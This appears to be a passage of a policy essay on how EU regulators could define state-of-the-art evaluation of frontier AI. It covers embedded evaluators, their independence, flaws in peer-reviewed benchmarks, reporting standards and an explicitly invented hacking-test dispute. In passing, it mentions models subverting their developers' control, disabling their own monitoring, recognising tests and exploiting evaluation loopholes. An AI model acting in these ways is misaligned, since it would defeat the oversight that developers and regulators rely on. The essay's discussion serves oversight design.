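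Apollo has put more thought than the letter into what embedded evaluators should actually test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims and that the evaluators try to verify or refute them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developers align and control it:

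- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect reasoning that led towards it.

The pilot at OpenAI examines the same four areas. Its advantage is that everyone knows beforehand what would count against the company. But some of the claims are much easier to refute than to verify. One transcript of a model disabling its own monitoring would disprove the claim about internal use. Finding no such transcript would not verify the claim, because six people can search only some of the records in four months. Their report would need to state how much they searched and how likely they were to notice an attempt to disable monitoring.

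Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The last problem is the hardest to fix by contract, because OpenAI can give Apollo everything it asks for and still release a model after reading a critical report.

### The AI Office scores the evaluators

If providers choose their evaluators, the AI Office needs a way to judge whether those evaluators are qualified and independent. It has been developing a system that scores them on both, and it presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected attended.

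The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports positive feedback, along with questions and concerns. Participants wanted the scoring system clarified, particularly the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office answered at the workshop and in a written report, and says these are its current views and may change as the field develops. The core requirements closely follow the Code's definitions of expertise and independence.

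Financial independence proved hard to score because METR relies on developers for free access to their models, while Apollo relies on them for fees. A rule against payment would favour METR and exclude Apollo, although both depend on the companies' goodwill. A better score might measure how much of an evaluator's work would stop if one provider withdrew everything it supplies.

The Office also has a conflict of interest, since METR is one of its contractors. If METR scored well, a rival evaluator could fairly ask who had checked the Office's judgement. The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria and the reasons for each score.

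The scoring system applies only to evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts it may appoint for its own evaluations from the July workshop. The same organisation could therefore face different tests of independence depending on who hired it.

The AI Office's next workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. In its call of 27 November, the European Commission asks who could grade embedded evaluators, and suggests a regulator such as the Office as one possibility. It also asks how to credit work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements, on what grounds a provider might redact a report, and how long a provider might delay one. Finally, it asks whether reports should state if redactions affect the conclusions, as METR's report of 5 November already does.

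The call seeks expert opinion on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations" and names the Evaluator Forum's letter and Apollo's principles as examples of what a proposal could contain. Private evaluators have therefore written some of the first material a regulator will use to decide what "state of the art" means for this kind of testing. They could do so without a mandate because they had done the work before anyone else. The Office especially welcomes people who have conducted embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon, which is a small group. Providers will also contribute their views. If the Office wants to know whether the evaluators' terms are too weak, it should also invite auditors from other industries, who have no contracts with AI companies to protect.

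### How dependent are they?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and holds no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The evidence on independence comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to recuse themselves.

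Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record on independence is better than its social circle would suggest. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research, and concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This case shows that METR will publicly criticise a company that gives it access, but not what would happen if its criticism threatened a major release.

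I'm more worried about how small the field is. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and advises the AI Office. Apollo works inside OpenAI, and its co-founder sits on the Scientific Panel, as do at least three signatories of the Evaluator Forum's letter. These people know each other, and many have worked for the developers or may later. If they share a mistaken idea about how to test for scheming, few outsiders are well placed to correct it.

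More funding is coming, but some of it creates new conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, or 40 times what METR wanted for one line of work. But Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. This seems to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

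### Certification, rotation and public money

Financial auditors have faced the same problem for much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) draws on their experience to propose audits in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and examine the whole company. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers and consider the top two infeasible for now. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work if governments adopted the plan.

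One proposal is a programme to accredit auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval.

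Certification would help guard against incompetent evaluators and against providers that shop around for a lenient one. It would also give honest evaluators a standard to cite when clients pressed for a more favorable report. But the certifier would have to know what a competent evaluation looks like, so certification doesn't settle who establishes the state of the art. Nor would it give evaluators access that a provider refuses to grant. And if the independence rules were as strict as those for accountants, too few qualified evaluators might be left to do the work.

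Rotation suits individuals better than organisations. EU law generally makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years, and the lead auditors after seven. Accounting has barely enough large firms for that to work. If three developers each needed two evaluators and only four organisations qualified, every replacement would already have evaluated a competitor and would know its secrets. Rotating individual staff after a year or two would be more practical, although they would take with them much of what they had learned about the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, either way. In such a small field, these would keep needed expertise out of evaluation for a time, since a developer is often the only place to learn how frontier models are trained.

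Public funding, or a levy that all large providers pay into a common pool, would free evaluators from the fear of losing a client. The European Central Bank already charges banks for their own supervision. An independent board could then assign evaluators to providers, so that providers could not shop around. Independent funding would not guarantee access, however, since METR already operates without developers' money and still needs their permission to examine their systems.

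Only a legal right of access would let evaluators work without the provider's consent. The Commission has this right under Article 92 and can appoint outside experts to exercise it. These experts could stay as long as the evaluation required, even if the provider disliked their last report. The AI Office would still have to find people who knew the work and had not recently been under contract to a provider, and many of the best candidates are now committed to embedding agreements with the companies.

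## Peer-reviewed research

Academic researchers can publish criticism of a provider's tests without asking the provider first, and many have no contract with one. Their established way of deciding whether a method is sound is to publish it, let other specialists criticise it, and see whether anyone else gets the same result. The Code treats having designed a "peer-reviewed or widely used" method as a sign that someone is qualified to run evaluations.

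### What a paper, a repeat and a summary can check

People who say "the literature" supports a method may mean that referees accepted a paper about it, that another team reproduced the paper's results, or that a group of experts surveyed the evidence and endorsed the method.

In peer review, a few specialists, usually anonymous, read a manuscript and advise an editor or conference whether to accept it. They can spot a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes further than the data. They seldom rerun the experiments, so they are unlikely to find a bug in the code.

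Researchers can check a result by reproducing it, but reproduction can fail for mundane reasons. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the official scores of three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework. On one benchmark of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and chance variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. On another benchmark, the scores could not be compared because the same published recipe picked different test examples after the row order changed in the data-processing software.

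Evaluation results sometimes fail to replicate because the model has changed. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran two mental-health benchmarks, and one gave stable results while the other didn't, probably because current models behave differently from the versions first tested. A regulator would have the same problem, because by the time the Commission decides a case, nobody outside the company may be able to run the disputed version.

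Even a perfect reproduction shows only that the same procedure gives the same number. Repeating GPT-5.6 Sol's first run on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness would probably have produced a similar score, which would have made a misleading figure look reliable.

Experts who summarize their field's opinion can weigh many papers at once and point out where they conflict. But the summary depends on who takes part, and any mistake that all the participants share will remain in it.

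### Does a mathematics test measure mathematics?

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities like personality that, unlike height, can't be measured directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score therefore wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models have handled poorly. A high score is good evidence that the model can solve AIME problems, but weaker evidence that it is good at mathematics.

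One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on a mathematics benchmark are as closely related to reading scores as to scores on other mathematics benchmarks, it may mostly be measuring reading.

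Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to validate. A virology quiz, for example, is meant to indicate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can compare quiz scores with how well novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help, but such studies are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically test whether the model helps people make an actual weapon.

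### What referees have let through

Large reviews of benchmarks suggest that peer review often doesn't enforce even basic statistical practice. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two of the paper's authors reviewed each benchmark. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither repeated their runs nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for replicating the published results.

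MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scored lowest, with 5.5 points against 11.0 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU had appeared at a leading peer-reviewed conference and was one of the field's most popular tests, so it meets both criteria in the Code's phrase "peer-reviewed or widely used".

Reuel and colleagues mostly checked design, documentation and code, and left construct validity to specialists in each subject. Bean and colleagues examined construct validity a year later with a much larger sample. They began with 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

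All 445 papers had passed peer review. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Nearly every paper was weak in at least one area. However, the people who coded the papers varied in their judgements. On 46 papers that two people coded separately, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

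Neither review covered papers that conferences rejected, so referees may have kept out much worse work. But the reviews show that a regulator can't assume a method published at a good conference has error bars or measures the right thing.

Many individual test questions are also faulty. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that 23% of 39 papers releasing multiple-choice benchmarks reported no quality control. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and companies had used others to promote new models. The agent reported a major flaw, such as a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct solutions, in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment benchmarks.

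Human experts checked 56 of the major flaws and fully agreed with the agent on 73% of them. If that rate held for the whole collection, nearly one task in five would have a major flaw, not counting any the agent missed. Faulty tasks can hide a model's ability, which in a hacking test would make a dangerous model look safer. When Wang and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, average performance rose by nearly 10% on each of two well-known coding benchmarks.

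Referees also judge one paper at a time, so nobody is responsible for gaps in the literature as a whole. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known, predefined risks. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The Code requires some open-ended testing, but a provider would find very few published benchmarks for it. Most of the 210 also relied on pass rates, and only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

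Research that checks benchmarks can fail in the same way as the benchmarks. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether superficial changes, such as relabelling the answer options, would alter models' scores on five safety benchmarks. On two of them, the scoring program used a built-in copy of the prompt and ignored the new labels. The model therefore saw the same text every time, and the benchmark would have looked perfectly stable. The researchers introduced another bug while repairing this one.

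A referee who saw only the results couldn't have found either bug. Li and colleagues studied just two small models and present their work as a case study, but it gives referees a good reason to ask for code and raw outputs before accepting an evaluation method.

### Seven months to a conference, two months to a new model

NeurIPS normally takes about four months to review papers, from submission in May to a decision in September, and the conference meets in December. Journals can take longer. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in *Nature* about a year later.

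OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, followed by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI thus released a new model about every two months. A paper on GPT-5.4 submitted to NeurIPS in May would reach the conference after OpenAI had released four newer models.

The publication delay matters less for papers about methods than for papers about scores. A well-argued paper on why hacking tests should keep a record of the model's reasoning would still be useful several models later, but a paper that declared a particular test hard enough might be wrong by the time it was published.

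Researchers work largely from preprints, which they post online before any referee has approved them. A preprint can reach a regulator within days of the experiment. Anyone can criticise it, but no review is required, and its authors don't have to answer critics.

The preprint by Yu and colleagues contains a small example of what can slip through. They estimate how often a model would comply with harmful requests in real use by multiplying the share of such requests it doesn't refuse by how common the requests are:

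estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For violence and extremism, the paper's table lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079. Multiplying the prevalence by the share of requests not refused gives about 0.0015, but the table has 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.848 and 0.0593 give about 0.0090, but the table has 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalence figures makes both printed results correct, so somebody probably mixed up two rows. The mistake doesn't affect the survey of 210 benchmarks, but it reverses which kind of request looks like the bigger problem. A referee who checked the arithmetic would have found the mistake, but many referees don't check it.

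Public argument can sometimes replace peer review. ARC Prize began reporting a second kind of score within about two months of OpenAI's complaint, faster than any journal could have handled the dispute. But this worked because a large company had a reason to complain about a low score and could rerun the test itself. A developer has much less reason to dispute a hacking test that makes its model look harmless, and outsiders who suspect a problem may not have the access to prove it.

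### Models and questions that academics can't see

Academics can usually study only the models available to them. Li and colleagues used two open models with seven billion parameters each, which are tiny by current standards. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI, at the US government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that they could assess its capabilities. A university group that was not among those partners had to wait for the public version, which had safeguards.

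The reviews of benchmark quality have the same gap. Reuel and colleagues designed their criteria for public benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues note that their sample misses tests that companies release without formal peer review. Much less is known about the private tests used in release decisions, and those tests matter most to the AI Office.

Companies can't safely publish some of those tests, because a detailed question about making a virus more dangerous could help an attacker. Authors can describe such a test in general terms, but then referees can't check the quality of the questions. A journal could show the full material to a few vetted referees, but other researchers still couldn't repeat the work. A method's absence from journals is therefore poor evidence that it is behind the state of the art.

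### STREAM

One response to these gaps is an agreed standard for what a company must disclose about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, which researches AI governance.

The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist on their own, then combined their drafts. They sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and revised it based on their feedback. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two recent company reports, so the authors could find wording that readers interpreted differently.

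The standard has 28 criteria. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and how far human graders agreed |
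| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

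The criterion on threat relevance is especially useful because, for full credit, a company must also disclose whether it chose its danger threshold before or after running the test. Readers can then tell whether the company might have moved the threshold after seeing the score.

STREAM also lets a company omit hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report. Readers still can't repeat the test, but they know that someone outside the company has seen the omitted details.

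STREAM can't establish which test is best, because it grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed". A provider could use a harness that discards reasoning and still get full marks for elicitation if it described the harness fully. The first version also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies. STREAM could reasonably be considered the state of the art in reporting one kind of test, and the AI Office could use it to ask providers for missing information.

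### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report covers far more ground and has official backing. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025. Governments nominated its advisory panel, and the EU's nominee worked at the AI Office.

The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. A team of more than 30 drafted the text. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior academics, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined version.

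The report makes no policy recommendations, and the advisory panel gives technical feedback without endorsing any regulatory approach. This probably helps governments as different as China's and the United Kingdom's to take part. It also means the report can't recommend which test a regulator should require. Its list of methods for analysing risk is alphabetical, from audits to system safety analysis, with a warning that not all of them will suit every developer. Bengio and colleagues say that benchmarks vary greatly in quality, but they don't rank them.

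The report is more useful as evidence of what providers should already know. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a provider that ignored this problem in the summer of 2026 could hardly claim it was little known.

The *International AI Safety Report* comes out slowly compared with new models, with 13 months between its first two editions. To narrow the gap, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published two interim updates, one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards and risk management in November. Such updates could report a serious flaw in a popular test within months, if someone had already made the flaw public.

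### When the experts disagree

Neither project asks its experts to reach a joint verdict. STREAM's outside experts gave advice, and its authors decided what to change. The International AI Safety Report's writers and chair consider reviewers' comments and adopt them "where appropriate". The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government involved. If the Commission cited a sentence from the report about testing methods, a provider could fairly ask which of the 100 experts agreed with it.

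The Commission would also have to be careful not to count the same experts twice. At least seven members of the EU's Scientific Panel helped with the 2026 report, so agreement between the panel and the report would be weaker confirmation than it appears. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, Maksym Andriushchenko led a chapter, and the informal reviewers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Marius Hobbhahn, Miles Brundage, Markus Anderljung and José Hernández-Orallo.

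STREAM handles disagreement inside companies better because it calls for disclosure of notable disputes over how to interpret a result. If OpenAI's biologists had argued about whether to count refusals as successes, readers would learn of the dispute.

Experts have no agreed answer to some questions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to study how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from AI. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires such modelling. They compared two leading proposals, one that works through scenarios step by step and one that uses a network of conditional probabilities. They did not choose between them and wrote that there was no consensus on the state of the art. A provider that had to model a risk at the time could have cited their paper to defend either approach.

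## A procedure for settling disputed claims

When experts disagree about a method, a regulator still has to decide whether a company should have used it. EU environmental law has had a procedure for this since the 1990s, and the German IT security industry has a simpler one that relies on a handbook. In April 2026, researchers proposed a procedure for frontier AI.

### How Seville chooses the best available techniques

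A large factory in the EU needs a permit, and its emission limits depend on the "best available techniques" for its industry. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* defines each word. "Techniques" covers both the equipment and how people build and run the plant. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it is economically and technically viable for the industry and the operator can reasonably obtain it, even if no plant in that country uses it yet.

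A bureau in Seville determines these techniques, one industry at a time. It belongs to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The process has five main steps:

1. The Commission forms a technical working group of experts from member states, industry and environmental organisations. These groups normally have more than 100 members, according to EU-BRITE's *More information on the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation*.
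2. The group decides what data it needs, and factories report their emissions and techniques in questionnaires.
3. The bureau drafts a reference document, and the group has at least eight weeks to comment.
4. The group holds a final meeting to agree on conclusions, such as the range of emissions that a plant using the best techniques can achieve.
5. A committee of member states votes on the conclusions, and the Commission adopts them as a binding decision.

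Permit authorities must then use the conclusions when they set limits, and existing plants normally have four years to comply.

The working group seeks consensus but can proceed without it. Under the European Commission's rules, members who disagree can have a "split view" printed in the reference document under their organisation's name, provided they submitted their evidence on time and support their position with technical, environmental or economic data. The rules grade data from A, for estimates based on plenty of fully representative information, to E, for an engineer's judgement based only on assumptions. Grades A and B are the most suitable for choosing a technique.

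The rules allow 24 to 39 months for the technical work. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Tabell över vad som hände/händer när i arbetet med BREF- och BAT-slutsatsdokumenten* (2025) gives actual dates for nine reviews. They took 62 to 84 months from the start of the working group to publication, and almost 72 months on average. The table shows the fastest and slowest of these reviews.

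| Stage | Waste treatment | Ferrous metals processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working group starts | June 2013 | November 2015 |
| Kick-off meeting | November 2013 | November 2016 |
| Factories report data | June to October 2014 | November 2017 to March 2018 |
| First draft | December 2015 | March 2019 |
| Final technical meeting | March 2017 | October 2020 to February 2021 |
| Member states' committee | April 2018 | June 2022 |
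| Publication | August 2018 | November 2022 |

The pandemic delayed several reviews, but the three of the nine that finished before it still took 62, 67 and 72 months. The drafting and formal steps after the final technical meeting took between one and two years. The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) calculates an average of 12.2 years between the date of the data and the date the conclusions take effect. At its 2026 pace of a new model every two months, OpenAI would release about 35 models during an average review.

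A dispute about an AI evaluation needn't take nearly as long. The Seville bureau has to collect and compare data from plants all over Europe, while frontier AI has a handful of providers and testers can often rerun an evaluation within days. The AI Office could adopt the bureau's deadline for evidence, data grades and named dissents on a shorter timetable.

The process also has support despite being slow. *Seville Process*, a paper by the German industry federation BDI, gives five years as the typical duration and calls for significant improvements. But BDI supports a uniform and binding standard across Europe, even though its members bear much of the cost. This may be partly because industry has seats in the working group and elected governments vote on the result.

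### TeleTrusT's handbook

Since 2015, German law has required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to protect their IT systems in line with the state of the art. The EU's data protection law also requires companies to take the state of the art into account when they secure personal data. Neither law lists the measures that qualify.

TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, publishes a handbook to fill the gap. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supported an English edition in 2019. The handbook covers measures such as multi-factor authentication and disk encryption. It answers a set of standard questions about each measure, and separately rates how widely specialists recognise it and how well proven it is in practice.

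The ratings place each measure on one of three rungs on the Kalkar ladder. New measures with little recognition or practical proof belong to the state of science and research, while well-known and thoroughly proven ones belong to the generally accepted rules of technology. The state of the art lies between them, so a measure can enter it as evidence accumulates and leave it once it is generally accepted.

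This method is quick and cheap, but it would work poorly for a new way of testing a model. When OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its reasoning, the evidence was strong, but few outsiders had tried the set-up on that benchmark. The handbook's scales would probably have classed the set-up as research. The Code's definition refers to the forefront of research, so it could include the set-up much sooner.

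The handbook has no legal force of its own, even with ENISA's support, so a company doesn't gain a presumption of conformity by following it or automatically break the law by ignoring it. A court or regulator can still treat it as evidence of what specialists considered adequate at the time. TeleTrusT's members include companies that sell security products, so a judge might ask who benefits from a high rating.

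The 2015 German law created a stronger route alongside the handbook. Industry associations could use their expertise to propose security standards for their own sector, and the federal cybersecurity agency would decide on request whether those standards were suitable.

### The Oxford and Future Society memo

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for the Code. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit.

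The memo's argument starts from the Code's definition of the state of the art, which goes beyond what providers accept as best practice. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), providers' acceptance can't validate a state-of-the-art method, so validation must come from the wider expert community, including academics, civil society and independent experts. Anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art, as long as their claim stands up to peer review, independent reproduction or a structured consultation of experts.

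The expert community may not be able to take the providers' place, because it has no membership list and no way of voting. Peer review, one of its main tools, has let through hundreds of benchmarks without basic statistics. If two groups of respected researchers disagree about a hacking test, the AI Office can't settle the dispute by deferring to the experts.

The memo has the AI Office formally assess disputed claims. The research community can still determine the state of the art, because epistemic authority is separate from binding authority. Researchers find out which method works better, and the Office decides whether their evidence is good enough to change what it expects of providers. The Office's decision can bind a provider even if it is wrong, but it doesn't change which method works better.

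Eder and colleagues propose three tests for the Office to apply, which they base on EU legal precedent:

- **Availability:** Providers must be able to use the method now. The inventor needn't publish every detail if doing so would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality:** The method should offer the best achievable balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, the Office can justify a more expensive method.
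- **Verifiability:** People other than the provider must be able to check the claim. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

Availability closely resembles the Seville definition. Proportionality already binds the Commission as a general principle of EU law, but nobody has a settled way to apply it to model evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a *Science* article by AI Office staff and outside researchers writing in a personal capacity, treats this as both a scientific and a legal problem.

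The procedure has three steps. First, people monitor for risks that current methods miss or handle badly. Then anyone can develop a better method and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses the method, with the Scientific Panel's help where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art.

Some monitoring already happens without the Office. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) catalogues gaps in current practice, and at least four of the memo's authors worked on it.

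The memo ends with five recommendations for the AI Office:

1. Issue guidance on how to assess the state of the art, for example on how to measure a method's effectiveness.
2. Create secure channels through which people can submit and share evidence.
3. Give the Scientific Panel a formal role in advising on contested or important claims.
4. Regularly collect information from existing networks, including safety institutes and the Office's Network of Evaluators.
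5. Keep a register of current state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

Most of these would need no new law. The panel can already write opinions on evaluation methods, and the *Science* article thanks participants in the Network of Evaluators' workshops, so that network is already producing ideas. The register would be the largest change. The Signatory Taskforce can tell providers about new methods, but with a public register, people who want to check providers' work could learn about them too.

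### A standing task force

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a permanent body about a year and a half earlier. Lisa Soder co-wrote both proposals. Vetted independent researchers would write evaluation standards and update them regularly, for instance every twelve months or after a qualified alert. They would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations run by providers, evaluators and the AI Office.

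Paskov and colleagues want evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Another organisation can run a portable test on its own systems without much extra engineering. The Code, published eight months later, requires all of these except portability. In a dispute, that omission could add weeks of delay, because a second team may have to rebuild the test before it can check the result.

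They suggest placing the task force in either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum. The Panel's members can't work for AI providers. The Forum, which gives technical advice to the Commission and the AI Board, could include industry experts, and the European standards body CEN has a permanent seat there. A task force in the Forum would know more about what providers can feasibly do, but its standards would be easier to dismiss as the industry's own.

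The two proposals differ mainly in how the work starts. The task force would write standards whether or not anyone had complained, so it could cover dangers that attract little attention. The memo's procedure depends more on people bringing evidence of a better method, but it could respond faster to a surprise. If the task force published its standards each January, a technique discovered in February might wait eleven months, unless the Scientific Panel issued an alert.

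The task force would also concentrate a lot of power, because the same people would write the standard, audit results against it, and decide which evaluators were fit to work. An evaluator who thought the standard was wrong would have good reason to keep quiet.

Paskov and colleagues identify other ways the idea could fail. The task force might not be able to match industry salaries, its rules could discourage new evaluators from entering the field, and standards could lead people to believe the risks were under control. The Commission took almost a year to recruit the Scientific Panel, so another new body would probably start slowly too. It would be easier to set up a small standing group within the panel to handle claims under the memo's procedure.

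### An invented dispute

The following case is invented, including all its figures and dates.

In February 2027, a provider tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks, and the model solves 44 of them, or 22%. The provider's danger threshold is 40%, so it judges the risk acceptable and releases the model on 1 March. On 12 April, a university team publishes results from running the same tasks on the public version of the model. With better tools, the model solves 110 tasks, or 55%.

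Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 28% for the provider's result and from 48% to 62% for the team's. The team sends its logs to the AI Office and claims that its set-up is now the state of the art and that the provider's test fell short of the state of the art in February. The Office could accept either claim and reject the other.

It first needs to find out which of the team's three changes to the tools made the difference, so it adds them to the provider's set-up one at a time.

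| Set-up | Score | Cost of a full run | Known in February? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's original | 22% | $6,000 | Yes |
| Model also keeps its reasoning between requests | 38% | $5,000 | Yes |
| Model also gets a debugger and similar tools | 47% | $9,000 | Yes |
| Model also gets new planning software | 55% | $30,000 | No, published in April |

#### What was available on the day of testing

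In February, the provider's own programming interface already let customers keep the model's reasoning, and the debugger was free and well known. Both were available in the Seville sense, even if no other provider used them in its tests. The planning software didn't exist outside the university. The provider should therefore be held responsible for a score of 47%, which is still above its danger threshold, and not for 55%.

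The provider could reply that the combination looks obvious only in hindsight, since each tool was known but nobody had combined them for this test. Patent examiners deal with the same problem when they ask whether a skilled person would have found a combination obvious on the filing date. The AI Office could test the objection by giving the model and the February literature to two specialists who hadn't seen the result, and asking them to build the best set-up they could in two weeks. If both got close to 47%, the objection would be weak.

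The choice of date also matters. If the debugger had first appeared between the end of testing and the release, the provider could say that it had to stop testing at some point. That is reasonable if the gap is a few days, but not if it is several months. Under the Seville rules, participants agree on a deadline for evidence, and the bureau accepts later evidence only in exceptional cases where it would make a substantial difference. A provider could likewise record a cut-off date before release, and would then have to justify ignoring any major development after that date.

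The planning software still matters for the provider's current duties. The April result could require the provider to update its report under Measure 7.6 of the Code, but it wouldn't prove that the provider did anything wrong in February.

#### What was proportionate

The provider's original set-up easily fails the proportionality test, because keeping the model's reasoning was both cheaper and more effective. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed the same pattern.

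The other three set-ups are harder to choose between. Those that find more ability also cost more, so all three could lie on what The Future Society calls the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". The memo's test can rule out a method that is worse in every way, but someone still has to decide how much an extra eight percentage points are worth.

Here the cost is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and the danger is serious, so the Office could reasonably expect a provider to use the $30,000 set-up from now on. That expectation might not be reasonable if the extra points cost $3 million or took six months of work by scarce specialists. The Office should publish its reasons for choosing a point on the frontier, because a provider could accept all the measurements and still dispute that choice.

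#### Whether the claim can be verified

The team's score may be too high because the model found solutions online or because the team tuned its tools to these 200 tasks. The Office therefore asks a safety institute to test the February set-up, without the new planning software, on 120 fresh tasks with no internet access. The model solves 54 of them, or 45%.

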